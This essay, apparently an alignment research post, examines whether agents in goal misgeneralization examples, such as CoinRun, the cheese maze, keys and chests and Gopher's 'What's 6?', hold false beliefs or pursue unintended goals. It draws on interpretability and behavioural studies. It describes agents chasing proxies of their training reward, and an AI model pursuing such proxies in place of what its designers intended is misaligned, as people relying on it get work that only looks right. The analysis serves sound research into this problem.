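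The lack of memory also weakens an argument against the belief reading. Repeated sightings of the coin in the corridor count against going right only if the agent can add them up, and a memoryless agent can't. If the agent can turn back, odds of about 3,000 to 1 are enough to justify going right from the starting square, however many times it looks.

### What would count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for saying that something inside a language model represents a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The standards carry over fairly well to a game agent:

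- **Accuracy.** The representation should be right about things that the model is in a position to know. In CoinRun, a signal for the coin's location should be correct on ordinary training levels.
- **Coherence.** It should be logically consistent, so a stronger signal for "the coin is on the left" should mean a weaker one for "the coin is on the right".
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across subjects or, for a game agent, across levels that look different.
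- **Use.** It should guide what the model does, so altering the signal should change where the agent goes.

A representation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a method for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity. The method was more than 80% accurate on simple factual statements, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The method had apparently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original statements.

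The accuracy standard is awkward for the belief reading, which is about false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking instead whether a belief is reasonable given the training data, but rejected this for models trained on vast amounts of ordinary text because it is hard to test. They allow that it may suit models trained on specially curated data. In CoinRun, for example, we know exactly where the coin was in training, and a reasonable learner would have concluded that it belongs at the right-hand end. They leave open how beliefs should change over time, which matters a great deal for deciding whether one is out of date.

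More recently, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested language models by their behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they gave models cases with an unknown fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf. Each model was asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely the fact was and others calling for a decision, often with stated costs or betting odds. They then inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

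The same number predicted decisions under different costs and odds, as we would expect of a belief that stays the same when the goal changes. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times before estimating a probability. About half the variation in the estimates depended on the reasoning a model had just written, so the models' beliefs came partly from their weights and partly from the text in their context.

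*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, also reports that larger models give more consistent answers when asked about their beliefs, though it notes ongoing debate over whether they have beliefs. These findings make it reasonable to speak of beliefs in capable language models, but they are no reason to expect beliefs in a small network that only plays CoinRun. Smolin and Wilder also studied only one-off decisions, and did not test whether models keep believing something after it stops being true.

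### "What's 6?"

One standard example does involve a language model. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021, a prompt containing ten short dialogues. In each, a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as *q* + *f*, and the computer asks for the value of each letter before answering. The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number.

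Gopher generalized correctly to one and three unknowns, but it asked a needless question when there were no unknowns. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" When the user answered 6, it correctly replied 8. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes the unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering. Alternatively, Gopher might have been trying to ask only necessary questions while believing that something is always unknown. The table shows how many questions each explanation predicts.

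| Explanation | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Goal of asking at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Belief that something is always unknown | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Belief that exactly two things are always unknown | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gopher's typical behaviour | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The results are evidence against the model believing that there are exactly two unknowns, even though that belief fits all ten examples. They don't show whether the model has the goal of asking at least once or believes that something is always unknown.

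That belief would be odd, however. By Laplace's rule, ten examples give odds of 11 to 1 that the next expression will contain an unknown, but Gopher could see the whole expression, and its prompt allowed for "zero or more unknown variables". To hold the belief, Gopher would have to treat the numeral 6 as an unknown.

One test would be to answer the model's question "What's 6?" with 3. A model that believed 6 was an unknown should then say that 6 + 2 is 5, while a model that asked only as a formality could still say 8. An answer of 8 would be good evidence against the belief reading. An answer of 5 would be weaker evidence for it, because a model that asked only as a formality might still defer to the user.

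A simpler explanation, and probably the most natural one, is that Gopher was predicting text, as it had learned to do. Its only training in this task was the ten dialogues in the prompt, and the computer's first reply was a question in all of them, so it was reasonable to predict another. This explanation doesn't require a desire to ask questions or a mistake about the number 6. But it isn't quite the belief reading, because the goal is to continue the text plausibly rather than to evaluate the expression. Gopher is also far weaker than current models, so the result doesn't tell us how they would respond to the same prompt.

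## Does the CoinRun agent believe the coin is at the right-hand end?

Someone who blames a false belief for the CoinRun agent's behaviour could mean any of three mistakes. The agent might want the coin and expect it to be at the right-hand end. It might want the coin but fail to recognise it anywhere else. Or it might want reward and think that reward comes from reaching the end. The published results fit the first explanation poorly, but they don't rule out the other two.

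### What the agent can see

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. They describe the experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues. In the training levels, the coin was next to a wall, and the level ended when the agent touched the coin. In the test levels, the agent could reach the coin wherever it was. Koch and colleagues admit that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to single out the coin, since nothing in training distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

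According to the documentation for *Procgen Benchmark*, each observation is an image of 64 by 64 pixels that by default shows only the area around the agent. A distant coin is therefore out of view at first, and a coin that the agent runs past soon disappears off the left of the screen.

We can therefore learn what the agent wants only from what it does while the coin is on the screen. Any agent that wanted the coin would start by running right, because that is where the coin has to be. An agent without memory also can't go back for a coin that has left the screen. It can't tell which way it is moving either, because the Procgen version of CoinRun dropped the grey patches that showed the agent's speed in the original game.

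The agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* has 256 units of memory, so it could in principle remember a coin it had passed. *CoinRun videos*, a page of randomly selected recordings of this agent, describes it still dodging monsters and obstacles on its way to the end of the level, where the episode eventually times out with no reward. But a network learns to use its memory only for things that help in training, and in training this agent never left a coin behind or had to search for one. Its failure to turn back is therefore weak evidence about its goal.

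The three possible mistakes predict different behaviour in some situations:

| Situation | Mistake about location | Failure of recognition | Mistake about payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A displaced coin comes into view | Goes to the coin, unless its expectation is extremely strong | Runs on | Runs on |
| The agent is at the end wall, with no coin there and the coin visible behind it | Turns back | Stays, if it also fails to notice that the coin is missing from the wall | Stays |
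| The displaced coin is made invisible | Collects fewer coins | Collects about as many | Collects about as many |

An agent that wants to reach the right-hand end for its own sake would behave as in the last column.

### Does it expect the coin at the end?

A strong expectation that the coin is at the right-hand end could explain why the agent runs past a coin on its way there. By Laplace's rule, finding the coin at the end in 100,000 levels would justify odds of about 100,000 to 1 that the next coin is there too. Those odds are enough to outweigh a single glimpse of a coin in the imaginary corridor described earlier.

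An outdated belief can't so easily explain what the agent does when it reaches the right-hand wall. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the same number of levels for the same number of steps. They show it jumping up and down against the wall, apparently forever, with the coin visible behind it. An agent that wanted the coin, and had merely expected it at the wall, could see where the coin actually was from a single screen, so it wouldn't need a memory to correct its mistake. The coin was also within reach, since another agent that they had retrained to go for coins went back and collected it in the same situation.

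This is a single example, but Armstrong and colleagues also tested the agent on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%.

With so many levels, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 3.63 percentage points. But the agent could have done slightly better than the baseline without pursuing coins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that it had simply learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, which would let it reach a few more coins by accident. This is plausible, although they did not measure how much each skill contributed. They also warn that their score is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues reported, because the two teams used different baselines.

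The retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, so the standard agent missed many coins it could have reached. Armstrong and colleagues retrained the agent with their own proprietary method, which gives them an interest in showing that the standard agent does badly. But their comparison with the crude baseline doesn't depend on that method.

Shah and colleagues tested more directly whether seeing the coin makes any difference. They made it invisible and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward as before. The result is an average over 1,000 test episodes and ten agents trained from different random starting points. They conclude that the agent got coins by running into them on its way to the end. If the agent had wanted the coin and relied at all on sight to locate it, it should have earned less when the coin was invisible.

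If the agent expects the coin at the end so strongly that nothing it sees makes any difference, this "belief" is again just a tendency to run right.

Another experiment seems at first to show an agent's expectation being disappointed. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a better-trained agent for help whenever it was unsure what to do. They measured its uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to its possible actions, so an agent that gave one action a probability of 95% counted as surer than one that spread its probability evenly.

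The agent asked for help most often at the far right wall and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest one interpretation, that the agent realizes there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected.

A simpler explanation is that the agent never learned what to do at a wall with no coin, because in training the level ended as soon as it reached the coin by the wall. An agent that only wanted to reach the end would also have no reason to prefer one action to another once there. And if the agent had wanted the coin and expected it at the end, a coin in the middle should have given it some reason to hesitate.

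### Does it register a coin that has moved?

An agent that doesn't register the displaced coin would run past it even if it wanted coins. The coin takes up only a few of the screen's pixels, and in training the agent saw it in only one kind of place.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a CoinRun agent that had trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as the agent of Langosco and colleagues. Neither agent had memory. Hilton and colleagues searched one of the network's middle layers for patterns of activity that matched objects in the game, then measured how much each pattern raised or lowered the critic's estimate of future reward. One pattern matched coins, and the critic used that pattern in its estimate.

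The critic's estimate of the agent's chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because of a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background. The shape happened to be next to a wall, and the network had apparently mistaken it for a coin.

So this network could respond to coins, or at least to things that looked like coins next to walls. We can't assume that it would respond the same way to a coin in the open, because a detector for "yellow thing beside a wall" would have found every coin in training. Hilton and colleagues point out that an agent can solve CoinRun with simple visual shortcuts, such as detecting a particular small arrangement of pixels. These shortcuts work well on training images but can give unpredictable results on others.

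jbkjr and Langosco used the same tools on levels where the coin had moved. They found that the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. Coins now turned up in several patterns, some of which also matched buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none of the patterns matched coins regardless of what was around them. They also ran the agent from *Understanding RL Vision* on these levels and saw it ignore the coin, except when it ran into one by accident.

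This looks like a failure of recognition, but jbkjr and Langosco called the findings "somewhat inconclusive". Jacob Hilton gives two further reasons for caution in a comment under their post.

First, the agent had trained on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares that show the agent's speed. The images were therefore even less familiar than jbkjr and Langosco had realized. The missing squares, as well as the moved coin, could have changed how the network processed the images.

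Second, they had used the altered levels both to choose which patterns to study and to measure the patterns' effects. A coin pattern might still have affected the critic, but too weakly for them to choose it.

These problems affect the early work on the network's internals, but not the main finding about its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained and tested their own agents on the Procgen version, and those agents also ignored the coin.

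Trinh and colleagues later studied the question differently, using an agent trained on the Procgen version. They trained two helper programs on levels with displaced coins. At each step, the helper either let the agent act or handed control to a better-trained agent. One helper received the image on the screen, and the other received only the activity in the first agent's second-to-last layer, shortly before that agent chose an action.

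| What the helper saw | How often it called for help with the coin present | How often with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The image on the screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal activity | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that saw the image had clearly learned to look for the coin. The other helper tended to ask for help near ledges, wherever the coin was. This was a good strategy because many coins in its training levels were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state "does not represent the coin at all".

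That goes further than their evidence. The helper received input from only one late layer, whereas Hilton and colleagues found their coin pattern in the third of five convolutional layers, which process the image. A network could detect a coin early on and discard the information before it selects an action. The late layer might also have contained information about the coin that the helper didn't use, since the helper could do well by detecting ledges.

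Even if the agent's network holds no information about coins, this doesn't favour the belief reading over the goal reading. An agent that wanted to reach the end would have no use for that information, so we would expect its network to discard it. If the agent wants coins but misses some because it fails to recognize them, there should be some sign that it goes for the coins it does recognize.

*Understanding RL Vision* shows that a coin affects the critic's estimate, but doesn't show whether it affects the agent's actions. It does show that the network's responses to other objects affect what the agent does. When Hilton and colleagues edited the network to weaken its response to buzzsaws, the share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, in tests on 10,000 levels. They did the same for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

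### Does it think the end is what pays?

The critic predicts reward, so it is the natural place to look for a belief about payoff. Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels and compared the critic's estimates with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

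The critic behaved as if reaching the end of the level brought the reward. If it had learned that coins bring reward, and could detect whether one was there, its estimate of future reward should have dropped when there was no coin at the end and risen when a coin appeared halfway through a level.

A failure of recognition could produce the same estimates, but only if the network both overlooked coins in the middle of a level and treated the wall at the end as if there were a coin beside it. The second error is conceivable, since Hilton and colleagues give an example of a background shape being mistaken for a coin. But if the network responds to the wall in the same way with or without a coin, saying that it mistakes the wall for a coin differs little from saying that it values the wall.

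Differences between the two studies could explain why a coin-like shape raised the critic's estimate in one while real coins had no clear effect in the other. Hilton and colleagues found their example by searching for unusual moments, and the rise was only three percentage points. Langosco and colleagues compared averages, which could hide a small effect, and studied a different agent with much less training.

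Langosco and colleagues also measured how sensitive the critic's estimate was to each pixel. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but the coin sometimes mattered, and they allow that it might be "somewhat important" to the critic. This method could not reliably show whether an object raised or lowered the estimate; buzzsaws, for instance, sometimes appeared to raise it.

Saying that an agent without memory has a payoff belief means more if the agent has a critic. The critic estimates reward separately from the choice of action, so we can ask whether the agent's actions fit that estimate.

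### The policy and the critic disagree

Langosco and colleagues tested this by replacing the solid wall at the end of the level with one the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually was in training. If the agent had acted on that estimate, it would have stopped there or come back after going through. Instead, it kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

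They conclude that the critic favours reaching the wall, the policy favours moving right, and neither favours the coin. In their words, the policy learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The test is less informative about what the policy would prefer if it had a choice. When the wall was solid, an agent that kept pressing right would stay next to it, so nothing in training taught the policy to distinguish moving right from staying at the wall. The area beyond the wall was also unlike anything the agent had seen. The agent may have gone through because pressing right had always worked, rather than because it preferred to be on the other side.

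Still, the disagreement makes it hard to attribute any single belief to the whole network. If the network believes that the coin is next to the end wall, that would fit the critic's estimate, but an agent that wanted the coin should then stop at the wall. If it believes instead that the coin is always further to the right, which was true at almost every moment of training, that would explain why the agent goes through the wall. But then the critic's estimate should not be highest before the wall.

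Explaining the behaviour by a mistaken belief about reward has the same problem. If the network wants reward and believes that reaching the wall earns reward, it should not walk away from the wall. The belief also wouldn't explain the behaviour if the critic had it but the policy didn't act on it.

The goal reading also has a problem. "Reach the end of the level" fits the critic's estimate, but "move right" better describes what the policy does when the wall no longer stops it. In 2021, before Langosco and colleagues published this test, Hilton commented that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to get to the end.

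The policy and the critic share a large network that processes the image, and each has its own smaller network that produces its output. They could therefore have the same information about the level and still use it differently.

We could set the critic aside, since only the policy chooses the agent's actions. The earlier paper by Koch and colleagues comes close to this view when it describes "move right" as a simple action pattern that the agent substitutes for the true reward. On this view, the agent has learned to keep moving right and to deal with whatever gets in its way. It has no false belief about the coin, and not much of a goal concerning the end of the level. This fits the behaviour well, but it makes CoinRun a less striking example of an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

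### Does it overlook the coin or ignore it?

In the same comment, Hilton gives two reasons why the coin pattern might have less effect on the critic when the coin has moved. The pattern might respond less strongly to a displaced coin, in which case the change is in the early part of the network. Or it might respond as before but have less influence on the later part of the network, which turns the pattern into an estimate of reward. Hilton guessed that it was probably a mixture of both.

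The first possibility is that the agent fails to recognize the coin. The second is closer to an agent that notices the coin but does not value it, as we would expect if it had the wrong goal or a mistaken belief about payoff.

None of the later results separates these possibilities. Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's final estimate, which the coin would not affect in either case. The helper in Trinh and colleagues' experiment received the network's activity only from a late stage, when the network could already have lost information it had earlier.

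The same question matters more for the policy, because the policy controls what the agent does. It isn't clear that the policy ever used the sight of the coin to decide where to go, even on ordinary training levels. If it didn't, the policy had no desire for coins that a false belief could have misdirected.

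## Do the maze agents know where the cheese is?

In the maze experiments, an agent steers a mouse towards a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from the Procgen suite and trained the agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

### Cheese in plain sight

A CoinRun agent sees only its surroundings, so at first it has to guess where the coin is. But the maze agent sees the whole maze at once, as Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) point out in the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. The cheese is tiny in the largest mazes, which fit 25 squares across 64 pixels, but it is on the screen from the first step.

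The corner is also on the screen, so an agent that wants the cheese and expects it in the corner would have to ignore both the cheese it can see elsewhere and the empty corner.

The agent could still have failed to recognise the cheese. It could solve every training maze by heading for the corner, so it never needed to learn what cheese looks like.

A recent theoretical result shows that the agent needn't have been mistaken about the maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a similar game in which the cheese is usually in a corner. Its main theorems assume that the policy observes the complete level, including the cheese. They show that a policy can pursue the corner and still score almost as well as possible in training, provided that the cheese is rarely anywhere else. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere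 in one level out of 10,000, ignoring it lowers the average reward by at most 0.0001. Training that stops slightly below the maximum score might never correct this.

The theorem shows that such a policy can exist, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce one. Even when the cheese is in a network's input, the network may not represent it, so we have to examine its internals to find out.

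### An agent that usually fetches the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which followed the forum post, did this for an agent closely related to the original. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks, each with the cheese placed in a top right region of a different size. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the one whose region was 5 squares by 5. Reaching the region wasn't enough to earn this agent a reward, so it had a reason to look for the cheese.

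Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

This is already hard to explain with a simple belief about location. An agent so sure the cheese was in the top right region that it ignored what it saw would not keep leaving the path to fetch cheese from other places. It would also be hard to collect this cheese by accident, unlike a coin that lies on the way to the end of a level.

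Three distances helped to predict whether the agent would get the cheese:

- **From the cheese to the top right corner.** The agent was more likely to fetch cheese that was near the corner. This was the most useful predictor.
- **From the fork to the cheese, in steps.** A longer walk made the agent less likely to go.
- **From the fork to the cheese, in a straight line.** Cheese that looked further away attracted the agent less, even after allowing for the length of the walk.

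Predictions using all three factors were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent gets the cheese. Without the distance to the corner, accuracy fell to 75.9%. The agent made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but wouldn't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner in another.

The effect of the corner fits either reading. The agent might value cheese less when it is far from the corner, or it might be less inclined to believe that cheese is there. The same ambiguity arose with the coins that were worth ten times as much at the far end.

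The effect of straight-line distance is more surprising, because an agent that wants cheese and understands the maze should care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to the cheese triggers the agent to pursue it, but they are rightly less confident about this effect than about the others. The two distances from the fork are closely correlated, and dropping the straight-line distance reduces accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The effect also vanished in three of the 13 networks they compared and reversed in one.

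### Finding the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the screen. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position in the maze. In channel 55, for example, the numbers were positive where the cheese was and mostly negative elsewhere.

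To test whether these channels affect what the agent does, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should affect the agent only when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

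The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location. The contrast was less striking on a broader measure, the change in the agent's action probabilities averaged over every square of 30 mazes. The change was 1.26% when the cheese's location in the other maze was random and 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. An average can hide large changes at a few important squares, but Turner had expected a clearer difference.

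Mini and colleagues then planted a false signal by setting a single number in channel 55, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

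They also found a way to make the agent ignore the cheese. They recorded the network's activity at the starting square with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity at every later step. In tests on 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often behaved exactly as if there were no cheese. Adding the difference instead had little effect. The forum post suggests that subtracting it removes the agent's ability to see cheese in that place, while adding it does little because an agent that already sees the cheese can't be made to see it more.

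A similar edit made the agent more likely to go to the top right corner. When Mini and colleagues combined it with the subtraction, the agent ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. This suggests that the agent's tendency to go to the corner is at least partly separate from its response to cheese.

### Registering the cheese and going elsewhere

In CoinRun, it wasn't clear whether the network's signal for the coin faded when the coin moved, or remained but had less influence. The planted signals help answer the same question about the maze. Mini and colleagues set the signal by hand to the same strength everywhere, so it couldn't have faded, yet the agent was less likely to follow it to places far from the route to the corner. The way later layers use the signal must therefore be at least part of the reason the agent neglects cheese far from that route.

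So this agent's network often encodes where the cheese is, and the agent still goes elsewhere. This counts against the claim that the agent doesn't notice displaced cheese. It also counts against the claim that the agent thinks the cheese is in the corner, unless a later part of the network overrides the earlier signal.

Someone who favours the belief reading could say that the later layers treat the signal as evidence and discount it when it comes from an unlikely place. But it is hard to see how the agent would have learned to do this. Overruling the wooden sign at the fork made sense because the sign was sometimes wrong in training. The sight of cheese was never misleading in training, so an agent that weighed its evidence sensibly would have learned to trust it.

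*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a later forum post about the same network, examines the final convolutional layer, which is much closer to the agent's choice of action. Activity in channel 121 of this layer was high when the path to the cheese led up. In mazes like those in training, if the channel's total activity was above 30, the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. High activity was no longer a reliable sign of this when the cheese was outside the training region. In a sample of 1,000 such mazes where the channel was highly active, the agent went up 95% of the time but usually didn't find the cheese.

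Editing the channel also changed the agent's behaviour. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the agent found the cheese 40% of the time without the edit and 52% with it.

We could call this channel an outdated belief that the way to the cheese is up, which was accurate in training but is often false now. We could equally call it an instruction to go up, which is closer to the post's description of a component that pushes for a particular action. In training, the cheese was up whenever going up was the right move, so the channel could have come to represent either. If it is a belief, the network contains an accurate signal for where the cheese is and an inaccurate one for how to get there, and we would need some reason to treat the inaccurate one as what the agent believes.

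### Is "the yellow thing pays" a belief or a goal?

Langosco and colleagues designed their other maze experiment so that location couldn't matter. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner.

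An outdated belief about location can't explain this, because the agent never had a usual location to learn and both objects were in view. The agent might instead believe that yellow things bring reward, but in an agent without memory, we can't distinguish that belief from wanting yellow things. The same problem arises with the end of the level in CoinRun.

The agent might also have mistaken the gem for the line. In training, everything yellow it had to find was a line, so the belief "the yellow thing is the line" was true then and is false now. That would be an outdated belief, but the agent's choice is equally consistent with a simple attraction to yellow.

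The agent may not have made a mistake. Its training reward was consistent with pursuing either lines or yellow things, and Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) offers a more mundane explanation, based on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze. A digital image stores separate red, green and blue values for each pixel. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one of these colour channels, and which channel they used was arbitrary. Yellow is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent that relied on the green channel would detect a yellow gem but not a pure red line. Such an agent is using a crude detector that worked in training, rather than judging that colour matters more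 than shape.

In more recent experiments, shape mattered more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as

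$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

An 89% preference for the gem over the line would correspond to a score difference of about 2.1. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the other pairs. Training did not require the agents' choices between unfamiliar objects to be this consistent.

Consistent choices make it reasonable to describe an agent as having preferences, but an object's score could reflect either how much the agent wants it or how strongly the agent expects it to bring reward. Brown and Young trained some agents on one goal and then another, and these agents often remained attracted to features of the first goal. A persisting goal could explain this, but so could a belief that the first goal object still brings reward. The second-stage mazes in this analysis contained only the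 new goal object, so the agents never saw the old one fail to bring reward and would have had no reason to drop such a belief.

### Is the cheese signal a belief?

A signal that researchers can read from a network may not be a belief, and the network may not even use it. The swaps and planted signals show that the cheese channels do influence the agent's actions, but people can still disagree about what to call them. The forum post describes channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter asks why it isn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief should change when the cheese moves. Someone replies that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as changing its motivation, because any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that don't look like motivations on their own.

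The commenter's description seems better for channel 55 alone, since that channel tracks where the cheese is. But we usually expect an agent to be able to use a belief for whatever it is trying to do, and the cheese channels aren't interchangeable. Turner and colleagues report that later layers use channels 55 and 42 very differently, and that editing channel 42 seems to affect the agent only in certain parts of the maze. They also say they don't yet understand in depth how the rest of the network uses these channels. The agent has only ever used the cheese's location to go there, so its training didn't push the network to keep information about the cheese separate from the tendency to pursue it.

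The evidence from inside the network makes it unlikely that the agent with the 5-by-5 training region is mistaken about where the cheese is. It fits better with Mini and colleagues' description of an agent that pursues cheese in some circumstances and the corner in others. We can infer much less from it about the agent in the standard example, which always found the cheese in the same corner square during training. The networks with the two smallest training regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 area, and a network that never had to look for cheese may have no signal for it.

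## Why do some agents keep collecting keys, shields or wood they should leave?

In three standard examples, an agent keeps collecting keys, shields or wood after they have stopped being useful. If a false belief explains this, it must be about what the world contains, such as how many chests there are to open, or how the world changes, such as how fast trees grow back. In the coin and cheese examples, a false belief would be about where something is. Beliefs about the future are harder to refute than beliefs about a coin's position, because nothing on the current screen directly contradicts them.

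### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted Keys and Chests from a Procgen game called Heist, following a suggestion Matthew Barnett made in 2019. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still tended to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests.

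Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". The second part is needed because opening a chest uses up a key. An agent whose only goal was to hold keys would avoid chests, and an agent whose only goal was to pick up keys would have no reason to visit them.

On the belief reading, the agent wants to open chests and expects every key to open one, as every key could in training. This is compatible with Rohin Shah's summary, in a comment under jbkjr and Langosco's post, that an agent trained where keys are rare "will later collect too many keys once keys become commonplace". Another commenter suggests that the agent's goal might be to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asks whether it then opens the chests. If so, it would be clumsily pursuing something close to the intended goal, and would earn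 the full reward a little late.

### What does a useless key cost?

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with a discount factor of 0.999, so delay reduces a reward's value at the same rate as in the corridor example. After a needless detour of 20 steps, a reward keeps

$$0.999^{20} \approx 0.980$$

of its value, so the detour costs about 2% of the reward it delays.

An invented level shows how collecting extra keys reduces an agent's reward. The level has three chests and six keys, and every trip from one object to the next takes 10 steps. An agent that fetches a key, opens a chest and repeats will open the chests at steps 20, 40 and 60. An agent that takes all six keys first will open them at steps 70, 80 and 90. If each chest earns 1 point, the first agent's discounted total is 2.88 and the second's is 2.77, about 4% less. The loss is much larger if the episode ends before the agent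 reaches the chests, because it then gets no reward for them.

When mistakes have such small consequences, they are weak evidence of what the agent wants or believes. Suppose an agent wants to open chests and has a key for the only chest in sight. It sees a second key, which would take 20 steps to fetch. Fetching it is worthwhile if the agent thinks there is slightly more than a 2% chance that it will open another chest. So even an agent that had almost given up its old belief about chests would have a reason to take the key.

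This agent would do even better to open the chest first and fetch the key afterwards, because it would get the first reward sooner. Gathering the keys first is therefore a mistake even for an agent that expects to need them all. But in training, a slightly inefficient order would have lost the agent only a small fraction of its reward, so training might never correct this, as in the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues analysed.

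Langosco and colleagues report that the agent earned much less reward in the test levels than in training. Part of this drop could come from the levels themselves rather than from collecting extra keys. An agent can open only as many chests as there are keys or chests, whichever is fewer, and this limit may have been lower in the test levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem when they rebuilt the game in 2025. Their ordinary training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most 3 chests in either kind of level. In the test levels, agents trained by a standard method still collected plenty of keys but opened too few chests. This continued until about 10% of the training levels had surplus keys.

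These agents observed each level as a grid of yes-or-no values instead of a picture, which makes it less likely that they overlooked the chests. If they believed that every key would open a chest, they believed it while observing ten keys and three chests. They may instead never have learned to compare the two numbers, because chests had nearly always outnumbered keys, and that would be a gap in their knowledge rather than a false belief.

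Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because keys provide more frequent feedback than chests. The difference can't have been large once the agent was competent, since each chest it opened required a key and there were enough chests for every key. But the agent always gets the key first, and in training a key was a good sign of reward to come, so the critic's estimate of future reward should have risen whenever the agent picked one up. That rise alone could have trained the policy to pick up keys without the policy learning that they open chests.

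### Keys the agent already has

One detail fits the belief reading badly. The top right corner of the screen shows icons of the keys the agent is carrying. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these icons instead of opening the remaining chests.

An agent that wanted to open chests and was already carrying keys would use them, whatever it thought about the supply of keys. So a belief that keys are scarce doesn't explain why the agent keeps collecting them, and neither does a belief that every key will open a chest.

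The agent made a mistake about the world, because it treated the icons showing the keys it carried as keys it could pick up. But this mistake would lead it to the icons only if it preferred getting another key to opening a chest. The mistake also doesn't look like an outdated belief, because the icons presumably appeared in training too and were just as impossible to collect. The agent would rarely have carried many keys during training, though, because there were always plenty of chests to use them on.

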